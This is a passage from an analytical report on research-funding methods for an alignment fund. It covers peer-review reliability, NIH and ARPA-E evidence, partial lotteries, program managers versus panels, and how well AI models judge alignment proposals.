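| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The last row covers the papers that the committees picked for special presentations. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Picking the very best work was therefore close to random, even though the committees were reading finished papers with results, which give reviewers more evidence than proposals do.

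The Alignment Project shortlisted only about one in eight of its 800 applications. If its reviewers disagreed as much as those at NeurIPS, a second group would have chosen a very different shortlist. The comparison is imperfect because many of the applications were probably much weaker than a typical NeurIPS submission and easier to reject.

Some of the inconsistency came from papers that could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that senior reviewers had marked as borderline, disagreement fell to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so a chooser can't treat unanimity among three or four reviewers as proof that they are right.

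### How many reviewers would be enough?

Averaging several reviews makes a score more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. Suppose a fraction *r* of the variation in single reviewers' scores reflects real differences between proposals, as the whole population of possible reviewers would see them. The rest, 1 − *r*, comes from the individual reviewer. Averaging *k* independent reviews leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore:

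*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A single review typically has a reliability of about 0.2. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 for medical research, but also one study that found 0.80. If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, the combined score of three reviewers has a reliability of about 0.43, and reaching 0.8 takes 16 reviewers.

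The last column of the table gives the chance that, of two proposals picked at random, the one with the higher average score is also the one that reviewers as a whole would prefer. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Reviewers | Reliability | Chance of picking the generally preferred proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 80% |
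| 16 | 0.80 | 85% |

The first few reviewers help most. Doubling the number from eight to 16 improves the chance of a good choice by only five points.

Reliability is sometimes lower still. For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with an average of about 26 reviewers per proposal. They estimated that ratings of a proposal's overall impact have a reliability of only 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with 12. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take 48. The NIH had eventually funded all these projects too, so reliability is probably higher in a pool that includes weak proposals, though half of the proposals reviewed were early versions that the NIH had turned down.

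Reviewers in that experiment agreed most about the investigator and least about the significance of the research. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers could judge investigators by counting grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but doesn't necessarily identify the best science. An alignment fund could get more agreement by giving more weight to applicants' records, but it would then turn away more of the newcomers it was trying to attract.

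Sixteen reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would have meant 12,800 reviews, or 6,400 hours at half an hour each. A funder could avoid most of that work by starting with two reviews per application and adding more only for those near the cut-off. But extra reviews only give a better measure of what reviewers think, which may differ from how the research turns out.

Holding a meeting is a poor substitute for more independent reviews. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Among individual reviewers it was 0.08. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but between panels that had discussed the same applications it was −0.05. Discussion had brought the members of each panel closer to one another but no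 closer to other panels. A funder that saw only the final scores would greatly overestimate its panel's reliability, so it should also collect and keep the scores reviewers give before the meeting.

### Do good scores predict good research?

The two best-known studies of how well peer review predicts success used the same NIH records and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, which ranks it against the others its committee reviewed that year, according to *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the first study. Lower scores are better, and the NIH generally funds applications in order until the money runs out.

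Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. On average, projects whose review scores were worse by one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary) produced 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The pattern remained after Li and Agha accounted for the investigator's earlier publications and grants, institution and career stage, so reviewers were not simply rewarding well-known investigators.

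Li and Agha's data included many grants with scores worse than 40, which would have little chance of funding today. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Among these, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If someone picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, ranking them by score would be correct about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

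The studies differ partly because Li and Agha estimated how much better the higher-scoring projects did on average, while Fang and colleagues measured how well a score predicts the outcome of a single project. A few projects produce famous papers and many produce little, so citations vary enormously, and a real difference in averages can still be useless for predicting how one project will do. Even in Fang and colleagues' analysis, a score ten points better was associated with about 96 more citations, and the median grant had about 128. Not all of that difference reflects good judgement, because recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations per paper. An agency that funds thousands of projects would still want even a fraction of that gain, but a fund with 60 projects could easily lose it to bad luck.

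They also covered different ranges of scores. Predictions look worse when researchers study only the strongest proposals, for the same reason that agreement does. If scores account for 25% of the variation in success across all the proposals a funder receives, and it funds the top-scoring fifth, scores would account for only about 7% among the funded projects, again assuming bell curves. The reviewers were useful largely because they rejected weak proposals, and neither study could follow projects that never received NIH money. This problem is common. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 successful applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, out of 2,063.

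Papers rejected by a conference can still be tracked, because scientists usually publish them somewhere else. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the program for NeurIPS 2014, traced 680 papers it had rejected in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Higher review scores predicted more citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The reviewers could tell poor papers from decent ones, but not which of the decent ones would be cited most.

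All of this research measures success by publications and citations, which are an uncertain guide to a project's value in medicine and a worse one in alignment. A paper on making models easier to train may collect thousands of citations from people who want to build more powerful models, while a careful demonstration that a popular safety method fails may get very few if the companies using that method quietly switch to another.

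### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and chance decides among those left, or among those near the cut-off. The argument for this is that small differences in scores mean little. Suppose three reviewers score each proposal, their combined reliability is 0.43, and the average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If one proposal scores 20 points more than another, there is about an 89% chance that reviewers as a whole would prefer it. If it scores one point more, the chance is 52%. A funder that treats the one-point difference as decisive is therefore already choosing almost at random, without acknowledging it.

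Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications, and the agency could then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. Fang and Casadevall argued for such a system more fully in *Research Funding*. In their data, grants with scores of 2 or better produced significantly more citations than the rest, so a funder could instead award those grants directly and draw lots for the others.

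Several funders have tried lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas with up to NZ$150,000. Reviewers check only whether a proposal is viable and could transform its field, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation has let its panels draw lots, but only when they cannot separate proposals near the funding line. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 in which every application for a small research grant that meets its quality standard enters a draw. It later reported early signs of a more diverse group of winners, though the lottery may not have caused all of the difference, since the applicants may also have changed.

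*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) reports that 63% of the New Zealand applicants who answered a survey favoured a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, only 40% were in favour and 37% against. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. Fewer than four in ten of the applicants surveyed replied, and winners were more enthusiastic than losers.

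A lottery has drawbacks. Reviewers' scores partly predict success even among good proposals, as Li and Agha found, and a lottery doesn't use them. Applicants may stop improving a proposal once it is good enough to pass, or submit several. A lottery also can't assemble a set of projects that depend on one another, as those in HACMS did. Reviewers still have to decide which proposals enter the lottery.

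Alignment research carries a particular danger because some proposals could speed up the development of powerful AI or produce tools that criminals could use. Experts would have to exclude these proposals before a lottery, and they may need to discuss a proposal for some time before noticing the problem.

In a fund like the Alignment Project, a lottery would work best at the first cut, where the 101 shortlisted applications went on to coaching and a further review rather than directly to funding. Suppose the sponsors were confident that 60 of the 800 applications should pass and 500 should fail, but were unsure about the other 240. They could shortlist the 60 and fill the remaining 41 places by lot from the 240, giving each doubtful application about a one-in-six chance. The panel would still examine every winner of the draw before the institute paid for anything. The institute could also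 truthfully tell applicants who lost the draw that their ideas had been good enough to consider.

A draw would also give the institute a fair comparison, which studies of the NIH lack. Winning and losing teams would differ only by luck, so the institute could follow both groups for a few years and see what the coaching and money had achieved. To test whether its reviewers can predict success, it would need to fund some projects they had scored lower and have other experts judge the results without seeing the scores. The UK's Metascience Unit, which the government set up to study and improve how it funds research, would be a good partner.

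### Can researchers or AI models judge alignment proposals?

*TASTE*, an experiment on alignment researchers by Baig, Joren and Benton, fits the pattern in other fields. Overall, as on the NIH panels, the researchers agreed no more with people outside their pair after discussing the proposals (49%) than before (53%). Agreement rose only on the judgements they felt strongly confident about.

A funder could fix some of the causes of disagreement. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time and a literature search would help with those. Another 21% came from different views about how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count, which a funder can settle by publishing weights for its criteria. But 23% came from different expectations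 about the science, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations, and no procedure can settle those before someone does the research.

Baig and colleagues built the experiment to test whether AI models could do this job. They used the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one proposal, and treated that preference as the correct answer. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. A stricter human estimate, using only the 50 of those 92 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, was 83%.

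Fable 5's score of 60% on 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from luck. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and if 19 models guessed independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one did as well. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more computing time to reason, which is some sign that the result was more than luck. But Sarah Wang's rerun in November 2026 gives little reason to expect quick progress, because two newer models scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

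The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. The researchers who supplied the labels had discussed the proposals, while each model worked alone. In reply to a reader on LessWrong, Baig accepted that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The 77% figure applies only to clear cases.

Each proposal answered a question, and the models gave too much credit to those that answered it closely, although they had been instructed not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter when they answered the same one. This mistake would matter a great deal to a government, because a call for proposals also poses a question. A model that screened applications could favour those that repeat the call's wording over those that point out a better problem, and applicants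 would soon learn to write for it. Switching the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points.

A model that matched every label would only have shown that it could predict what one experienced researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which worked. If the researchers shared a mistaken belief about alignment, a model would score better by repeating the mistake than by correcting it. GPT-6.2 Astra's result could mean poor judgement, bad luck or a consistent preference for something that researchers undervalue, and we can't tell which from the labels.

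Other tests do use outcomes, though none measures success in alignment. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest, and they did badly. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), models received a fixed research problem, designed a series of experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

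For now, AI models look more useful for improving proposals than for choosing among them. For each application, a model could look for related earlier work that the reviewers might not know about and suggest a cheaper experiment. It could do this for all 800 applicants before the deadline, whereas the Alignment Project's sponsors could coach only 101 teams. A mathematician with a good idea and a badly designed test would then have a better chance of getting past the first reader.

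## Do program managers choose bolder or better projects than panels?

Critics of review panels say that averaging reviewers' scores weeds out daring ideas. A proposal that one reviewer loves and two distrust gets a middling score and loses to one that nobody minds. Critics of program managers reply that one person with a budget will back favourites, such as former colleagues or methods they once used. The MIT economist Pierre Azoulay points out in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (2023) that hardly anyone in science doubts that peer review punishes risk. The evidence for this is much weaker than the widespread agreement would suggest.

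Researchers have good evidence that some program managers choose different projects from panels, some evidence that they take more risk, and very little evidence about whether their projects turn out better. Almost all of this evidence comes from energy, medicine and basic science. People on both sides tend to treat these three claims as one, but a manager who picked projects at random would choose differently without being bold, and a bold manager could lose a lot of money.

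### Do panels punish risk?

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 rounds of funding under the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants the agency renewed. They call a project risky if its possible outcomes are more varied, or less well understood, than those of the other projects the scientist could have pursued. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

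| Sign of risk taking | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Findings that disrupted earlier work instead of consolidating it | 11.1 points lower |
| A move away from the scientist's own previous research | 6.9 points lower |
| A topic unlike what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points lower |

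The largest of these gaps means that risky grants were about a quarter less likely to be renewed. The penalty was larger for new investigators. When risky grants were renewed, patents later cited their papers more often than papers from safer grants, which suggests that panels had held risky grants to too high a standard.

Some of the penalty may have other causes. Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred risk from how the first round of research turned out, so a panel that refused to renew a failed project may have been punishing the failure rather than the risk. They also had public records only of funded grants, so they could not distinguish scientists who never applied for renewal from those whom a panel rejected. A scientist who has moved to a new subject has a reason not to renew the old grant.

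Novel research, as distinct from risky research, won renewal more often than other work, though an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty for novelty. A project can be novel and still low-risk, for instance if a team applies a standard test to a model that nobody has tested yet.

Much of the caution probably arises before a panel meets, when scientists decide what to propose. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private program, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) offers a theory of why. Reviewers have to judge a proposal by what they expect it to find, whereas they can judge finished work by its results, and scientists choose what to propose with those reviewers in mind. A program manager who is willing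 to take risks can't do much if all the proposals are cautious. Managers in the DARPA tradition have some protection against this, because they write the call for proposals themselves and look for people to answer it.

### What ARPA-E's directors picked

ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, collects outside reviews of every full proposal but lets program directors depart from them. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law that created the agency gives directors renewable three-year terms and wide discretion in recommending projects. The agency therefore has a record of what its reviewers preferred and where its directors departed from those preferences.

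*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's files on 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. On average, three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for impact, technical merit, qualifications and management. Applicants could reply to the reviewers. The director then recommended projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agreed.

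To estimate what a panel would have funded, Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals in each program by average reviewer score and selected as many from the top as ARPA-E had actually funded. For a battery program that funded nine of 74 proposals, for example, they selected the nine with the highest averages. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were not among the hypothetical panel's selections. If program directors had ignored the reviewers' scores, the figure would have been about 69%. The directors agreed with the reviewers more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

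That settles the claim that managers choose differently, at least for this agency. But other officials with the same legal freedom might not use it. The Good Science Project, which campaigns to improve American science funding, has pointed out that the NIH's panels are also only advisory under federal rules. Yet the NIH departs from the order of scores only about 5% of the time, according to figures cited in *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023). ARPA-E's staff told Goldstein and Kearney that their agency had a culture of risk-taking, and its directors leave after a few years, so they have no long career there to protect with safe choices.

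### Is a taste for disagreement a taste for risk?

When two proposals had the same average score, ARPA-E's directors preferred the one that reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that directors were about 14 percentage points more likely to fund a proposal scored 3, 4 and 5 than one scored 4, 4 and 4. Directors seem to have been drawn to proposals that at least one reviewer loved. A high top score raised a proposal's chances, while a low bottom score made no clear difference after controlling for the top score. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the evidence that directors favored disagreement in general weakened, but the evidence that they favored proposals with an enthusiastic reviewer got stronger.

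They also tested whether 15 words in the reviewers' comments predicted a director's choice beyond what the score already did. Only "creative" did, and with that many words tested, it could be a fluke. Reviews describing a proposal as "risky" or "ambitious" had higher scores on average than reviews that didn't. These reviewers knew the agency wanted risky projects, so a funder may be able to make a panel bolder by telling it what to look for.

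Disagreement is a poor measure of risk, however. Reviewers can disagree about a safe project because one of them misread it, and a single review carries so little information that the spread among three scores is largely noise. Directors also passed over high scorers for reasons unrelated to boldness. They wanted several technical approaches in each program, and a reviewer who saw only a few proposals couldn't know which approaches were missing. Some directors also mixed safe projects with risky ones. Many of the low-scoring projects they chose may therefore have been cautious ones that added a missing approach. The evidence suggests that ARPA-E's directors took more risk than its reviewers would have, but nobody has measured how much more.

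Scientists, like the directors, seem to somewhat favor projects that reviewers disagree about. Carson and colleagues asked NIH-funded researchers to choose projects as if they were the official in charge. In one experiment, 313 of them ranked sets of four real projects, each with 30 invented review scores. The average score mattered far more than anything else. Improving it by one standard deviation made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while increasing disagreement by one standard deviation added 1.8 points. The NIH's usual method of ranking by average gives disagreement no weight. Carson and colleagues estimate that using the scientists' preferences would change about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% if the agency used the preferences of those who knew the subject best.

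The scientists who worked closest to a project's subject had the strongest preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about, which is encouraging for a fund that relies on insiders. In a separate experiment, 250 scientists picked four projects out of ten and then learned that they could afford only three. They tended to drop the one that reviewers disagreed about most. When they could afford a fifth, they showed no particular preference for a controversial one. A fund whose budget is cut may therefore become more cautious, even if the same people are choosing.

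No money was at stake in these experiments, and only 9% of the scientists contacted took part. They also saw 30 scores for each project, and disagreement among 30 scores is much more informative than disagreement among three. Still, the results suggest an easy reform, in which a panel could rank proposals by average score but reserve a few places for those with a passionate supporter. Some foundations go further and give a reviewer a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think.

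### Did the directors' choices turn out better?

Goldstein and Kearney compared the finished projects above and below their imaginary line. Overall, 45% had led to at least one publication, 42% to a patent application, and 32% to some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. The low-scoring projects did about as well as the high-scoring ones on each measure.

"About as well" is a rough estimate because there were only 165 projects. The low-scoring group's rate of patent applications could have been anywhere from about 20 percentage points lower to 25 points higher. Projects that had received a very low score from any single reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. That was one of 15 comparisons, so it may be luck, but perhaps directors should have given those very low scores a little more weight.

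Even a precise finding of equal results could have two explanations. The directors may have spotted merit that reviewers missed in the low-scoring proposals. Or the scores may have had no bearing on success, in which case choosing at random among all 74 battery proposals would have worked just as well. Telling these apart would require results from the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, and there are none because ARPA-E didn't fund them.

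The measures also miss what the agency is for. ARPA-E hopes that a few projects will transform the energy system over several decades. About 90 of the finished projects came from below the line. If each had a 2% chance of a transformation, there would be about two such successes among them, and with a 1% chance there would be about one. Nobody could distinguish between those by counting, even after waiting 30 years. (Kearney invests in companies through a firm that backs some of ARPA-E's start-ups, though he and Goldstein are candid about most of these limits.)

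Comparing ARPA-E with other agencies doesn't isolate the effect of project choice either. Its managers work closely with their teams, and Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* notes that they can quickly end a project that fails to progress. A manager who chose no better than a panel could still get better results by ending failing projects early.

A government could test this properly by funding some projects that only the manager wanted and some that only the panel wanted, then having outsiders judge the results without knowing who had chosen each project. If 30% of the manager's choices succeeded and 20% of the panel's did, the test would need nearly 300 projects from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project funded 60 in total, so an alignment fund could contribute to such a test only alongside much larger funders in other fields.

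### Grants with no outside review

From 1990 to 2006, the NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research scheme let program managers award grants on their own judgement. A scientist usually talked to a manager first and then sent a proposal of a few pages, which no outsider reviewed. The usual limit was $200,000, though most grants were much smaller. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, report that the agency made 4,972 of these grants, totalling $284 million.

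Managers could spend up to 5% of the agency's budget this way, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the NSF didn't reward its staff for taking risks. The 0.6% figure, together with the NIH's 5%, suggests that officials in an agency built around peer review will mostly defer to it, even when the rules don't require it.

The scheme did attract ideas that scientists were nervous about showing to a panel. A quarter of the grant holders surveyed said an extremely important reason for applying was that a panel would probably find their idea too risky, new, controversial or unconventional. In the early 1990s, for example, one researcher wanted to read DNA by passing it through a microscopic hole. No refereed paper had suggested this, and it needed both chemistry and physics. The idea worked and helped to found a new method of sequencing.

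Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the grants to transformative results, compared with the 3% or so that a National Academies report had suggested for high-risk research. They concluded that managers had been too cautious, since a risky program should fail more often. By that reasoning, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the program, because even failures could be credited to the managers' courage. The figure is also suspiciously high, because it implies nearly 500 transformative results at around $570,000 each, an implausibly low price for a breakthrough. The evaluators relied partly on what grant holders and managers told them, checked it against citations, and had no comparison group.

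Two-thirds of the scientists who replied had used their results in an ordinary, fully reviewed proposal or planned to. Of those who had already submitted one, 73% had won a grant, 18% had been turned down and the rest were waiting. They were a selected group, so their success wasn't all due to the small grant. But the grant let a manager pay for the first evidence on a strange idea, which a panel could then examine when making the larger funding decision. An alignment fund could do the same. Five per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would have paid for 27 grants of £50,000, perhaps for applicants whom a sponsor found intriguing but could not justify shortlisting.

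### Funding people for longer

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which supporters of program managers sometimes cite, is good evidence, but not about program managers. It studies the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich American non-profit that supports biologists. The paper compares 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. It gives more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the institute's scientists before the appointments.

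The institute's scientists went on to publish 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. They also moved into newer subjects. Azoulay and colleagues emphasise that these scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. They take this as a sign of riskier research, since scientists who were simply better should have had fewer flops. But the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so flops made up roughly the same share of their work, and the increase in top-cited papers is stronger evidence than the increase in flops.

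A jury of senior scientists chose these people, and the NIH also uses panels, so the study compares funding terms rather than program managers with panels. The institute appointed most of its scientists for five years and usually renewed them at least once. The first review was lenient, and the institute gave anyone it dropped then two more years of money to wind down. Its scientists could abandon a failing idea without asking permission because the funding was for the person. The NIH's grants lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

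Besides different funding terms, the institute's scientists had generous budgets and a prestigious affiliation, which may have attracted better students and more citations. Azoulay and colleagues could match the two groups only on observable traits, such as earlier publications and NIH funding, and the jury may have noticed promise that those measures missed.

An episode they recount shows why freedom after the award can matter more than the award itself. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and unanimously thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was not worth pursuing. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't taken their advice, and in 2007 he shared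 a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of the project. Plenty of other scientists must have ignored good advice and wasted their grants, and we don't hear about them. But Capecchi could succeed without anyone predicting it, as long as he was free to move the money.

Alignment funders have often chosen short terms, such as AI Forge's 12-month contracts. A researcher who spends eight months finding out that an idea is wrong has little time left to try another. A panel could pick ten people and fund each for five years, which would give them the freedom that Howard Hughes scientists have. This would not require a program manager.

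### Does a faster choice make a better one?

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that program officers who can choose projects themselves make grants faster as well as taking more risks. According to the institute's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*, the NSF overtook the much richer NIH in issuing grants for pandemic research in March 2020. The NSF's own staff could approve quick grants for urgent work.

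But speed seems to depend more on the number of stages than on who decides. For ARPA-E's 2024 open competition, short concept papers were due on 16 July, and the agency expected to announce its choices the following April (*Vision OPEN 2024*, 2024). In between, applicants had to write full proposals and reply to reviewers. The Howard Hughes institute's reviews of its scientists ended with an oral defence before a panel but took only six weeks, because the institute asked for just five papers and a short research plan.

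Speed matters more when the subject is changing quickly. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete 50% of the time. At this rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months. The table applies that rate to several funders' timetables.

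| Decision | Who decided | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Private funder | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Howard Hughes review | Panel | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| NIH grant | Panel | At least 3 months | At least 1.8 times |
| Alignment Project | Sponsors, panel and board | About 5 months | 2.6 times |
| ARPA-E's 2024 competition, as planned | Program directors | 9 months | 5.7 times |

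Whether this makes a choice outdated depends on the project. A tool that helps today's models check code could be pointless by the time the grant arrives, because the next models may not need it. ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition for this sort of reason. A study of how one model behaves loses much of its value once people stop using that model, and an experiment designed around something models can't do may no longer work if newer models can do it.

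Theoretical questions stay relevant for longer. The ELK contest's question of how to make a system report what it knows will be just as important five months later, and so will the economists' question of what an AI system should remember. A funder can therefore spend longer on theoretical proposals and find reviewers who understand them well, although models are improving at mathematics and may answer some of these questions before the grant starts.

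For most other projects, the months spent choosing are a small part of the problem. If METR's trend continued through a two-year grant, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold before the work ended. Cutting the decision from five months to six weeks would do little for a team that then had to follow a fixed plan for two years. The funder could help more by asking winners to update their plans when the money arrives and letting them change course later without a new competition. A program manager can approve such a change in a meeting. If a fund uses a panel that disbands after choosing the projects, it also needs someone who stays on with the authority to approve changes.

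## Does inside knowledge outweigh inside bias?

People who know a subject well, whether they sit on a panel or manage a program, usually have a favourite method and a few friends and rivals in the field. A researcher who has spent ten years on one way of supervising AI will spot a badly designed test of it sooner than an outsider would, but has also built a career on the claim that the method deserves funding. A funder that excludes everyone with such a stake therefore loses many of the people who understand the proposals. Whether it should exclude them depends on how much their knowledge improves funding decisions and how much their bias distorts them, and economists have measured both effects in medical research.

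### How Li separated knowledge from favouritism

A committee might fund more applicants from a reviewer's own area because the reviewer favours that area, or because the reviewer can recognise and vouch for its best work. We can't distinguish these explanations from the number of grants alone. Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found both effects at the NIH and concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The figures below come from Li's 2013 working draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which describes the method in detail.

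Li studied 93,558 applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a tie is intellectual rather than personal, since the NIH barred co-authors, advisers and colleagues from judging each other's applications.

Good scientists get cited more, so applicants whom reviewers have cited would do better even before an impartial committee. To get around this, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. Permanent members serve for four years and typically take eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members take one or two and have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent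 and temporary members have similar publication records, and many people serve as both at different times, so applicants cited by permanent members should be no better than those cited by temporary members.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research whether or not they win the grant. She therefore looked for papers that each applicant published on the proposal's topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She measured quality by the citations to those papers.

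In simplified form, she estimated:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *Q* + *d* × *R* × *Q*

Here *Q* is quality, in hundreds of citations, and *R* is 1 if the applicant's one related reviewer is permanent and 0 if that reviewer is temporary. The coefficient *b* measures favouritism, which raises the chances of good and bad applications alike, while *d* measures how much knowledge makes the committee respond more strongly to quality. Li estimated *b* at 0.49 percentage points, *c* at 0.67 and *d* at 0.42. The table shows what these estimates imply, compared with an uncited application whose related reviewer is temporary.

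| Later citations | Related reviewer is temporary | Related reviewer is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 points |
| 100 | +0.7 points | +1.6 points |
| 300 | +2.0 points | +3.8 points |

An application that went on to earn 300 citations gained about 1.8 points from having a permanent member who knew the work, and only half a point of that was favouritism. An application that went on to earn no citations gained only the half point from favouritism. These effects are modest, given that about one in four applications won funding.

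Much of the apparent favouritism disappears after adjusting for differences between applicants. Before any adjustment, each additional related permanent member was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding. Adjusting for the applicant's record cut this to 1.5 points, and comparing only applicants with the same total number of related reviewers cut it to 0.7. The unadjusted link between being cited by committee members and being funded therefore overstates the problem nearly fivefold.

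Li then simulated what the committees would have funded if they had treated applicants related to permanent members like unrelated applicants. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the funded research produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the published version at around 3%. A funder that excluded such reviewers would therefore get slightly worse research and would also have to find replacements.

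A funder might accept a 3% loss for the sake of fairness, and there are reasons to think bias does more harm than the simulation implies. If scientists in a subfield mostly cite one another, citations partly measure the same closeness that produced the bias. The simulation also takes the applicants as given, but bias can change who applies. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might look at a clubby field and never enter it. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* makes a similar point about established researchers, who may put less effort into their work if they expect reviewers to be against their field.

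The committees also differed widely in how much they favored better applications. At the median committee, an application one standard deviation better was 6.3% more likely to win, and at a committee three-quarters of the way up the range it was 13% more likely. In the bottom quarter or so, better applications were less likely to win. These differences were far larger than the change in the simulation, where treating related applicants as strangers would have lowered the median only to 4.7%. Who sat on a committee and what they were looking for apparently mattered more than whether they had cited the applicants.

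### When the closest experts are the harshest

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own subject, which suggests that closeness does not only produce favouritism. They ran their experiment in the first round of a real grant competition at an American medical school, which had asked for ideas about diseases of the endocrine system. They randomly assigned 142 of the school's researchers to 150 short proposals, and each researcher scored 15 of them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The researchers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

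Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each reviewer's expertise was to each proposal by comparing the standard subject keywords of the reviewer's papers with those a librarian had assigned to the proposal. The closest reviewers gave scores about a point lower than the most distant ones, a large difference given that the scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Reviewers were assigned at random, so differences between the proposals can't explain the gap. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores instead of by everyone's moved the average proposal by 32 places out of 150.

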